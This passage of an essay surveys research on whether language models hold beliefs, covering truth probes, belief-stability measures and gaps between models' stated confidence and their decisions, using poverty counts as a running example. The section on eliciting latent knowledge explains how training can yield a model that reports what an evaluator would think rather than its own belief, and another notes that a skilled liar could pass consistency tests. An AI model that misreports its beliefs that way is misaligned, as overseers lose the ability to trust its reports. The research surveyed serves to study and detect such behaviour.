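Hardly any of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six probes did worse than chance. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data did not fix the problem for negated scientific facts, even though the training data already included the same facts without the negation. Herrmann and Levinstein report that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent (guessing would get about 50), depending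 on the layer and the training method.

A probe that does worse than chance on negated sentences may have learned to detect whether the things in a sentence belong together. Such a probe would accept both "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and it would be wrong about nearly every negated sentence.

This failure mostly no longer matters, because researchers can include negations in the training data. Later probes also handle some other logical combinations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on sentences joined by "and", and somewhat less well on sentences joined by "or".

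### True, or widely accepted?

Negations are easy to add to a training set, but it is harder to separate truth from other properties that coincide with it on settled facts. Wide acceptance is especially hard to separate from truth, because researchers would label a true statement false if almost everyone rejected it.

A probe for acceptance could give a higher score to whichever of the World Bank's extreme poverty counts, old or new, was more common in the training text. That score would not show which definition of extreme poverty the model applies.

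Two experiments offer evidence on whether truth probes detect that people accept a claim, but neither settles the question. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared claims that people believed in some past era with claims that were false by that era's standards as well as today's. The direction that separated these two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's direction, so the probe was not simply detecting that somebody once believed a claim. The paper acknowledges that the probe might still have tracked how likely or coherent a statement sounds. The comparison also did not test whether the probe tracks what people accept today.

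*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained false facts into models and then applied truth probes to them. On multiple-choice questions, the probes strongly tended to classify the false facts as true. This tendency was weaker on chat transcripts, but there the probes also tended to classify the false facts as true in the original model, so they may simply have worked badly on that format. A probe that detects a model's beliefs should classify a false fact as true if the model has come to believe it, but a probe that detects what the training text asserts would do the same.

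If labels cause the trouble, one might try to do without them. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and never says which is true. If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises

loss = (1 − p₊ − p₋)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)².

The first term penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

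This method can be used on disputed claims, which nobody can label, but it would tend to report a firm belief about them whatever the model's attitude was. Someone who follows Field might give both "More than 750 million people were extremely poor in 2024" and its negation a credence of 0.05. A probe with those outputs would have a loss of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.0001 for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards one output near 1 and one near 0 for every pair. The method also did poorly on settled facts in LLaMA 30b, where Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies of 50 to 57 percent.

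### Testing all four criteria together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested linear probes against all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. In each model, they probed the *residual stream*, which holds the activations that each layer reads and adds to, and individual *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another.

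Large models did well on accuracy. Altering the activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior, which is the evidence needed to show use. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, as needed for uniformity. The results were particularly good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays.

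The result on use is the most valuable because it shows that the models use the information the probes detected, but it doesn't separate truth from acceptance. If a model tends to affirm whatever is widely accepted, shifting its representation of a statement towards "widely accepted" will also make it affirm the statement. The result on uniformity doesn't separate them either, because settled facts in every subject are widely accepted as well as true.

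### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two categories, true and false, gives a number for any input, even one that is neither. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes a further requirement, *selectivity*, which means that a probe should not call a statement true or false if truth is absent or undefined. Its probe has a third category, "neither", and was trained partly on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

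Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) built on this work in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* with a framework called P-StaT. They tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, they used two kinds that are neither: statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean," and statements about invented things like Norminsk, which should not appear in any model's training data.

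They then changed which statements counted as true. In one version of the experiment they moved a group of "neither" statements into the true category, retrained the probe, and checked whether it still classified ordinary truths as true. In the other they put 100 of the "neither" statements in a prompt, followed by a real statement, and asked whether the real one was true, false or neither. The *retraction rate* is

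true statements no longer classified as true / true statements classified as true at the start.

The table gives median rates across models. Each range for the prompts covers two groups of statements of that kind.

| Subject | Prompt with invented things | Prompt with fiction | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 51–53% | 17–27% | under 2% |
| Word definitions | 49–67% | 29–34% | under 8% |

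Unfamiliar statements generally reduced the models' stability more than familiar ones did. Dies and colleagues therefore link stability to familiarity, although they could only estimate what the models had seen in training, partly from the probabilities the models assigned to the words.

The low rates in the last column show that a line drawn through activation space can put some nonsense on the true side without leaving many truths on the other. They don't show that a model's beliefs are firm internally even when its answers change, because retraining the probe leaves the model's activations for "Surat is located in India" exactly as they were. The prompt does change the activations, but a model that has just read a hundred claims about places like Norminsk may be unsure what the questioner means by "true", and the experiment counts an answer of "neither" as a retraction.

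The retracted statements are more suggestive because they include the closest cases in the study to an ill-defined quantity. In 12 of the 21 models, they included borderline classifications, such as "A violin is a string", and in 6 they included statements about places with a disputed or complicated political status. Dies and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and leave disputed claims for later work.

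A probe fitted to settled facts may not be reliable for a claim with no settled truth value, and adding a third category, "neither", only partly solves this. "Norminsk is in Jamoates" lacks a truth value because Norminsk does not exist. "More than 750 million people were extremely poor in 2024" lacks a settled one because it is true under one poverty line and false under another. A model could recognise the first sentence as nonsense merely because "Norminsk" is unfamiliar, but the second contains no unfamiliar words. So if the probe failed to return "neither" for the poverty claim, that would not show that the model takes the claim to have a truth value.

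A more modest use of the probe seems legitimate. By either poverty line, more than 500 million but fewer than 900 million people were extremely poor in 2024. If the probe gets both of these claims right, along with claims that name a line, that would show it works on this subject. An output of 0.5 for "more than 750 million" would still be hard to interpret, because it could reflect a middling credence, a blend of two definitions, or the limits of the probe.

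### Stability among a model's other beliefs

A belief might also count as stable if a model would keep it when supposing other things it takes to be true or possible. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) take this idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. According to the *Lockean thesis*, to believe something is to give it a probability above some threshold. Leitgeb's stability theory also requires the probability to stay above that threshold when one supposes any other claim that one doesn't disbelieve.

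Their example is a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The two beliefs look equally strong until one supposes that Oslo is in Sweden, which conflicts only with the second.

Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so a belief that fails in one case counts the same as a belief that fails in every case. The graded version measures the share of cases in which it survives:

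γ(P) = number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t / number of claims x.

Here x ranges over the other claims that the model believes or leaves open, and t is the threshold. If there are 200 such claims and P stays above the threshold given each of 176 of them, then γ(P) is 0.88.

To estimate these probabilities, the researchers used the three-category probe, treating "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement. For the conditional probability, they probed the model on sentences of the form "Given x, P". They set t to the lowest probability of "true" that the probe assigned to any believed statement. They tested 12 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on the same three subjects as P-StaT.

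City locations were the most stable, with a typical γ of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical treatments. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same statements tended to be unexpectedly fragile across models, but this may partly reflect the measurement, because the models were all tested on the same statements with the same probing method.

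The researchers then matched pairs of beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model about each belief three times in conversation. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, which is the study's headline result of 83.3 percent. This result is less decisive than it looks, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero in 24 combinations. It lay wholly above zero in 11 and wholly below zero in one. "Movement" also included becoming *more* confident. I would take the result as a sign that γ measures something connected with behaviour, but I would not rely on the result's size. The researchers say that the probe's outputs are not observations of a unique credence inside the model, and that the absolute values of γ depend on the estimation method.

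For an ill-defined quantity, a higher γ can be misleading. Suppose a model believes that more than 750 million people were extremely poor in 2024. It should still believe this when it supposes that Paris is in France, but not when it supposes that "extremely poor" means living below the old line adjusted for inflation, because only about 540 million people lived below that line. A belief that survived both suppositions would get a higher score, even though it would be less connected to its subject. It would be better to have separate scores for suppositions about the world and suppositions about the definition, but the theory currently gives every supposition equal weight.

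### When the wording changes but the fact does not

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models' activations across different ways of asking for the same thing. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 4,411 items on factual knowledge and mathematical reasoning, and 76,766 queries that vary the wording, format, context or language. They ran it on 16 models from the Qwen, OLMo, Gemma and Llama families.

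For each item they recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. Asking in another language shifts the activations for every question in similar ways, so they estimated this common shift and removed it. What remained was the item's own drift, d, which they divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. Their measure of stability is, in essence,

stability = 1 / (1 + d).

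A score of 0.5 therefore means that asking the question differently moved the item's internal representation about as far as the distance to another fact. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, a drift of nearly one and a half times that distance, yet it answered 81 percent of them correctly. A model's behaviour can evidently be much steadier than its internal states, or at least than this measure of them.

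Stability still predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would keep answering correctly. Among items it answered correctly at first, it later answered 83.8 percent of the high-stability ones correctly under a kind of variation not used to measure stability, compared with 66.3 percent of the low-stability ones. With a second measure, based on whether the items keep the same arrangement relative to one another, the figures were 90.1 and 65.8 percent. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 0.784 to 0.811 while stability fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

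Shi and colleagues also replaced a reworded question's activations at the last token with those from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when they used activations from a different item of the same kind. Between 40 and 50 percent of the way through the model, the rates were 38 percent with the original question's activations and 36 percent with the other item's.

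The late activations clearly affect the answer. But by that stage the model is about to produce its next word, so the researchers may have transplanted the word "Mexico" rather than a belief about which country a town is in. The evidence for a belief would be stronger if transplanting the state also changed the model's answer to another question that depends on the country.

One comparison from this study would also work well for poverty counts. When Shi and colleagues replaced a fact with another of the same kind, stability changed by about 0.44 to 0.47, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 when they kept the fact and changed its surface form. This is an internal counterpart to Mamaev and colleagues' comparison between redefining a concept and rewording it. However, every item in EpiStableBench has a fixed answer, so nobody has yet used it to compare two definitions of one quantity.

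### Probing for numbers

All of these experiments used settled facts, mathematical problems or deliberate nonsense. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, studied statistics closer to the quantities at issue here, such as unemployment in individual counties and the total assets of firms. A simple linear model trained on the activations of open language models estimated these figures better than the language models did in their written answers. A few dozen labelled examples were enough to train it.

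So a model's activations may contain more information about a social quantity than an unqualified figure in its reply suggests. But this doesn't show that the model believes the linear model's better estimate. The activations might hold a county's region, industries and income, and the linear model might learn to combine these into an unemployment rate that the language model never computes.

Researchers also choose the definition when they choose the labels, because Buckmann and colleagues' method learns to reproduce whichever statistic it is given. If the researchers supplied a broader unemployment rate that included people who had given up looking for work, the method might well learn to predict that rate from the same activations. Success with both rates would show that the activations contain information about both, but not which one, if either, the model uses when someone asks about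 "unemployment".

A model may also represent numerical beliefs in a more complicated way than along a single direction. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2 samples from a normal distribution and studied how it represented the mean and the spread. The representations lay along curved surfaces. Pushing the activations in a straight line took them off the surface and changed things the researchers had not meant to change. That experiment used numbers in a prompt and had no social concept to define, but it suggests that steering a model along one direction to raise its poverty count could also have unintended effects.

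### Could training make a model report its beliefs?

Probes would matter less if developers could train a model to say what it believes. How to do this is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" facts are ones that the people asking can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower result than its title suggests.

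One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. If every training label is right, the model can score perfectly either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would think. These two policies give different answers only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training contains no such code.

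The main theorem generalises this. It assumes that training rewards whatever answer an evaluator thinks most likely, that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method doesn't favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Such a method *may* produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish that it will, or how likely this is. A companion theorem has a stronger conclusion but requires the evaluator to make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances then simulates the evaluator. This result holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

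Both results concern feedback on behaviour, so they don't rule out a method that also uses a model's activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible source of feedback.

The framework also assumes that the developers and the agent share one set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. "How many people live below $3.00 a day?" can meet this condition. The theorem then describes a real risk, because an evaluator who checks answers against the World Bank's estimate might train a model to predict that estimate rather than give its own best guess. "How many people live in extreme poverty?" does not refer to one variable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

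Extending the definition of honesty to such questions gives odd results. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value that the agent thinks most probable. In the earlier example, a city had about 300 protests by a loose definition and about 100 by a strict one, with standard deviations of 20 and 10. Suppose a model is 60 percent confident that the questioner means the loose definition. The single most probable number is still 100, at about 1.6 percent, against 1.2 percent for 300. By this definition, the honest answer would follow the meaning that the model thinks less likely, only because the model knows the strict count more precisely.

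### What a positive result would need

To show that a model has beliefs about the number of people below each poverty line, researchers should first fit a probe for numbers on quantities nobody disputes, such as the populations of countries, and then apply it unchanged to poverty. If they had to fit a new probe for each line, they might only be reconstructing each count from other information, as in the unemployment case. Herrmann and Levinstein make this requirement strict. They would count it as a different decoding scheme even if truth lay along the same line in activation space for another subject but pointed the opposite way. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a direction for factual truth stayed roughly constant for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's own topic. Researchers would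 therefore need to test a poverty probe in the middle of long conversations about poverty as well as on isolated sentences.

The probe should also find a different state for each definition. For each of the $3.00 and $2.38 lines, it should return the figure the model itself gives. Rewording a question should change the state much less than switching lines does.

Then the researchers should alter the state for the $3.00 line. The model's answers about that line should change however the question is worded, and so should its answer for the share of humanity below it. Its answers about the $2.38 line should stay the same. If those changed too, the researchers would have altered something more general, such as a tendency to give large numbers or an association with the word "poverty".

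It would be worth probing the question without a specified poverty line only after all this. The state behind "about 700 million" might match the one for $2.15 a day, and altering that state might also change the unqualified figure. If so, the model would have a belief about the number of people below the old line, which it reports as the number in extreme poverty. The unqualified question might instead produce a state that matches none of the definitions and affects only the reply. The figure would then be a remembered phrase, even if the model repeated it consistently.

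## Must the model act on the figure it states?

Researchers who can't see inside a model can give it a decision to make, to test whether its poverty figure affects anything besides the reply. A model can state that 820 million people live on less than $3.00 a day without using that figure anywhere else. If researchers ask it, in a separate conversation, to budget for a programme that pays each of these people $200 a year, a budget of about $164 billion would fit the figure, but $60 billion would not.

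People often judge whether someone believes what he says by how he acts. When a man says the ice is safe but walks around the lake instead of crossing it, his friends will probably conclude that he doesn't trust the ice. They could be wrong, because he may be almost certain that it would hold but so frightened of freezing water that a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling in puts him off.

### What a single choice leaves open

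A doctor's decision to treat a patient depends in the same way on both belief and fear. Let p be the doctor's probability that the patient has the disease, F the cost of treating a healthy person and M the cost of missing a case. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not treating has an expected cost of p × M, so treating is the better choice when

p ≥ F / (F + M).

A doctor who considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should treat a patient if the probability of disease is at least 10 percent. For a doctor who considers them equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. If both treat the same patient, they may still disagree widely about how likely the disease is.

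Economists who run experiments on people often avoid this problem by assuming that their subjects want money, but as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, a model may not. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, therefore tried to estimate what models value. They asked four models for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, to diagnose the patient or defer. They treated the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs and calculated which relative weights on misses, false alarms and deferrals best explained its decisions.

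With these fitted costs, the stated probabilities implied the diagnosis the model gave in 61 to 82 percent of cases. The costs that the models reported when asked accounted for only 24 to 58 percent. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to match the diagnoses. Some models also deferred on almost every patient, and a deferral cost near zero would fit that behaviour whatever the model believed about the patients.

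The researchers also told the models the true probability for each patient, which should have changed only the models' beliefs if beliefs and values were separate. The improvement the researchers predicted on that assumption had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). The correlation rose to 0.75 when they let the fitted costs change too. The models deferred less once they were given the probability, as if deferring had become more costly. Telling a model the World Bank's poverty count might likewise change both what it takes the count to be and how readily it recommends spending.

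*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from economic experiments on models. In its approach, researchers infer a preference from many choices rather than from one action or one questionnaire, and they still have to test whether that preference is stable.

### Two conditions that don't depend on the model's values

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by mostly the same group, sets out two conditions that a stated probability must meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions. The conditions apply whatever the model's values are, so the paper avoids estimating them.

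The first is that the stated probability should contain everything the model's decisions reveal about the outcome. In symbols,

P(θ | p, a) = P(θ | p),

where θ is whether the patient is ill, p is the probability the model states and a is its decision. Take 100 patients whom a model rates as 30 percent likely to be ill, 30 of whom are. It diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as well. If 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60, the decisions separated the sick from the healthy better than the stated probabilities did, since those were all the same. The model had information that its stated 30 percent left out.

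The second condition is that choices should shift in order as the belief rises. For any two stated probabilities p < p′,

Σ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) dₐ.

Here qₐ(p) is how often the model takes action a when it states p, and dₐ is how much more that action is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With only two possible diagnoses, this condition means the model should diagnose illness at least as often when it states 60 percent as when it states 30 percent. With deferral as a third option, the researchers didn't know the values of dₐ, so they let a model pass if its choices met the condition for at least one set of values.

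They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though most failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15 percent for Llama. The models did better on the second condition. Their choices were clearly in order in nine combinations and clearly out of order in only one, Llama on fever. In the other six, the data were consistent with either a rising or a flat pattern.

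Both conditions are necessary because a useless system can pass the first. If a system states random probabilities and makes random diagnoses, its diagnoses contain no information about the patients, and so none that the stated probabilities omit. A system that passes both conditions behaves, on the cases tested, just like some roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief. The researchers say that passing is closer to failing to disprove the belief than to proving it, since a skilful enough liar would also pass.

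The argument also assumes that the model values only the action and the outcome, not other facts about the case. Suppose a model states honest probabilities but prefers to treat older patients out of concern for them. Older patients are more often ill, so its decisions will predict illness better than its stated probabilities do, and it will fail the first condition. The researchers count such a preference as part of the model's belief because nothing in its behaviour would distinguish the two. This is reasonable, since otherwise one could explain any behaviour by inventing a preference for each case. But it leaves these tests unable to fully separate beliefs from values, even when everyone agrees who is ill.

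### Sixteen answers from one belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could predict a model's responses to many different prompts about the same case. This is close to a direct test of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one player's role. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

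For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. In three of them it had to say how likely the event was, once as a number, once as a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among ranges. In the other 13 it had to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote the player out. One of these 13 gave no guidance about when to say yes. The rest came in four matched sets, and the three prompts in each set should all lead to the same decision.

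In the set built around a probability of 20 percent, one prompt is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 percent. Another is a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.2. In the last prompt, missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 4p without screening and 1 − p with screening, and these are equal when p is 0.2.

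| Prompt | Patient with p = 0.30 | Patient with p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen at 20 percent or more | Above the threshold: screen | Below the threshold: don't screen |
| Bet at 4 to 1 | Expected gain of 0.50 points: accept | Expected loss of 0.25 points: decline |
| A miss costs four false alarms | Screening costs 0.70, not screening 1.20: screen | Screening costs 0.85, not screening 0.60: don't screen |

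Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one *latent belief* z, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly but that influences all 16 responses. The number the model states varies randomly around z. For each yes-or-no decision j,

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) and βⱼ must be positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If that point is at z = 0.2 and βⱼ is 3, the model says yes 8 percent of the time at z = 0.1 and 83 percent of the time at z = 0.3. A larger βⱼ makes the switch more abrupt.

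They estimated αⱼ and βⱼ from one group of cases. In a new group, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and accounted for about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Giving each case two latent numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

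Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate in unfamiliar conditions. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two kinds of prompt, such as thresholds and bets, and used it to predict decisions for the third kind. They did the same across domains, for example using kidney disease and Werewolf to predict decisions about experiments. This is better evidence for belief than accuracy on familiar prompts, because an observer who had learned only how a model responds to bets would have no basis for predicting its response to a cost table.

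For the best models, the single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance that all the other responses together provided, measured as improvement over chance. The share was much smaller for the weakest models.

The matched sets revealed *framing effects*, which are changes in a decision caused by how it is presented. Weaker models often required a higher probability before saying yes when the decision was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder point out that this caution needn't be irrational, because a risk-averse person would do the same. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they show these results, the effects largely disappeared and the switch from no to yes came close to the instructed threshold. This matters because a vague impression of how ill each patient seems could be enough to rank patients correctly, but not to switch at 5 percent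 or 33 percent as instructed.

The results show that capable models respond to a case as if they had a degree of belief about it, but not that the belief existed before the prompt. Each prompt contained the patient's profile or the game's transcript, so a model that made a fresh estimate from that information each time would also produce matching answers. (Smolin and Wilder found that estimates for one case differed between separate runs of reasoning, which bears on whose belief z is.) A poverty count is different because the prompt contains no household survey, so the model has to supply the information itself.

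Smolin and Wilder don't claim that predictive success settles what belief is. Decision theorists use "belief" for almost any probability that helps explain a choice. Jessica Hullman defends this convention in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* with a comic dialogue in which an audience objects to every substitute for the word.

### When models don't act on what they state

Other experiments have found large gaps between stated confidence and action. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models how likely the future events in questions from the forecasting site Metaculus were. They then gave the models $100 of imaginary money and the odds on each question, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that thinks an event 70 percent likely should bet on it if the odds imply 50 percent. No model bet more than 79 percent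 of the time on the side its stated belief favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

The models mostly understood the task, since all but one consistently bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss. But the betting prompt on future events, unlike the belief prompt, included the market's estimate, and a sensible forecaster might revise their own estimate after seeing it. This could explain why bets were too small. It doesn't easily explain bets on the wrong side, because a forecaster who moves part of the way towards the market's estimate should still bet in the original direction, only less.

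In another experiment, the same models could either answer a trivia question or use a search tool that they were told was reliable. They generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but for some models there was almost no connection. In a further test, when the researchers told the models that their answers were wrong, the models sometimes abandoned answers they were confident in and defended ones they weren't. Models whose stated confidence was more accurate were not reliably more consistent (the average correlation was 0.17), though seven models are too few to measure this well.

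Pal and colleagues offer two explanations. Methods of measuring confidence might miss the belief the model acts on, or the model might have no fixed confidence at all. They think both are probably true to some extent. The title of Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests another possibility, that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how firmly it is committed to an answer. Such a number could help predict whether the model will stick to its answer even if it is a poor guide to how the model bets.

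Penalties for wrong answers produced an even larger gap. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and no answer scored 0. Answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 91 percent for a penalty of 10 and 99 percent for a penalty of 100. Models almost never declined to answer, even at the highest penalties. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51 percent when the penalty was 10 or more. It made the choice its stated confidence implied, whether to answer or decline, on only 19 percent of questions. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

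Wang and colleagues also calculated that if the models had followed the rule, GPT-5-nano's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have risen from −0.688 to −0.004. They take such gains as a sign that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. But a model that refused every question would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored even with the rule applied. Most of the gain therefore came from answering less, so it is weak evidence that the models knew which answers were wrong. A perfect match between confidence and action would also prove little here, since a model could achieve one by claiming certainty about everything and always answering.

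In a different setting, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that models were overconfident about which tasks they would complete, although most predicted their successes better than chance.

Models can also misidentify the reason for a choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. For each kind of option, the researchers used 4,800 of a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each quality. These weights correctly predicted 80.4 percent of new choices. But the quality the model named as most important was the one with the largest estimated contribution to the choice only 61.0 percent of the time.

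Some of these mismatches were close calls between two qualities, but others seem to have been real mistakes about what drove the choice. In 314 cases, the model named a different quality from the one with the greatest estimated weight. Removing the information about the quality with the greatest estimated weight changed the model's choice 59 percent of the time, while removing the information about the named quality changed it only 36 percent of the time. Freedman and Toni conclude that models have "superficial beliefs", meaning that models choose as if guided by rough priorities that shift somewhat between prompts and that the models can only partly put into words. These are priorities, not probabilities, but a model that cites its poverty count as the reason for recommending more aid could be wrong about its reason in the same way. A researcher could change the count in the prompt to see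 whether the recommendation changes.

### Bad beliefs and bad decisions

When a model makes a costly choice, it may have misjudged the probability or failed to act on a good estimate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated these by giving models tables of data from which the true probability could be worked out, and then stating the costs of each mistake. They divided the total loss, compared with the best choice, into

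total loss = belief loss + optimisation residual.

The *belief loss* is the extra expected loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the true one. The *optimisation residual* is the expected loss from what the model actually did, minus the expected loss from acting on its stated probability. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 2, a miss has a loss of 8, and the true probability is 0.3. Raising the alarm then has an expected loss of 1.4, and staying silent has an expected loss of 2.4. A model that states 0.15 should stay silent by its own estimate, so its belief loss is 1.0. If it raises the alarm anyway, the residual is −1.0 and the two sum to zero, because the model made the right decision, though not on the basis of the probability it stated.

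In the simplest tasks, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning lost nothing at any combination of costs. With reasoning turned off, it made many decisions that didn't fit its stated probabilities. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, it chose the action that followed from that probability only 87 to 90 percent of the time, whereas with reasoning it did so reliably. As the tables became more complicated, models that had done perfectly on the simple ones made mistakes, mainly because they estimated the probabilities badly.

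Sun and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in different ways. Rewarding it for accurate probabilities improved the probabilities it stated, but improved its decisions much less when it made them in separate conversations. Rewarding it for good decisions improved its decisions but hardly changed the probabilities it stated. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model trained on decisions may have learned a shortcut from the data to the action. So a model can act well without its decisions depending on anything it would state about the matter.

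### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the models. Pal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, the Gemini 2.5 models and three small open ones. Smolin and Wilder also found weak and inconsistent behaviour in small models, but most of it was absent from GPT-5.6 Terra. Reasoning also matters. Every prompt in Smolin and Wilder's study told the model to reason before answering, while one of Pal and colleagues' belief measures allowed only "T" or "F" as an answer. If a model reasons before it bets but not before it states a belief, the two may differ even if they would match had it reasoned both times.

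The choice a model faces can also trigger a habit. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, some models deferred on nearly every patient. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models answered nearly every question, although declining was the sensible choice. Developers train chatbots to be careful with medical advice and to be helpful when asked a question, which could produce both patterns even if the models were equally confident in both settings.

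The studies also use different standards. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis estimates a separate switching point for each prompt. If a model were told to screen patients at 20 percent but screened only those above 60 percent, it would therefore still count as predictable, and the misplaced threshold would appear only in the separate analysis of framing. Wang and colleagues' method would record a failure for every patient between 20 and 60 percent. The ranking measure doesn't penalize a model for making the same decision in every case, such as always answering, because the measure requires both yes and no decisions.

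The more lenient standard seems right for deciding whether a model has a belief, because people with firm beliefs also misjudge bets, ignore penalties in exams and misunderstand instructions. A pattern of decisions that no single estimate could explain would count against the model having a belief. Someone who relies on the model to follow a budget rule should use the stricter standard, since a belief that leads to the wrong decision is of little use to them.

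### Testing decisions about poverty

The first of the two conditions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* requires a known outcome. Researchers can compare a model's diagnoses with who was ill, but they can't check whether "more than 750 million people were extremely poor in 2024" is true until someone chooses a poverty line. They could apply the condition separately to each line. For instance, they might ask a model how likely it is that more than a fifth of a country's people are extremely poor, and whether it would fund a programme there. They could then test whether the funding decisions help predict, beyond the stated probabilities, which countries have more than a fifth of their people below $3.00, and repeat the test for $2.15. Only countries where more than a fifth of people are poor by one line but not by the other would show which line the decisions follow.

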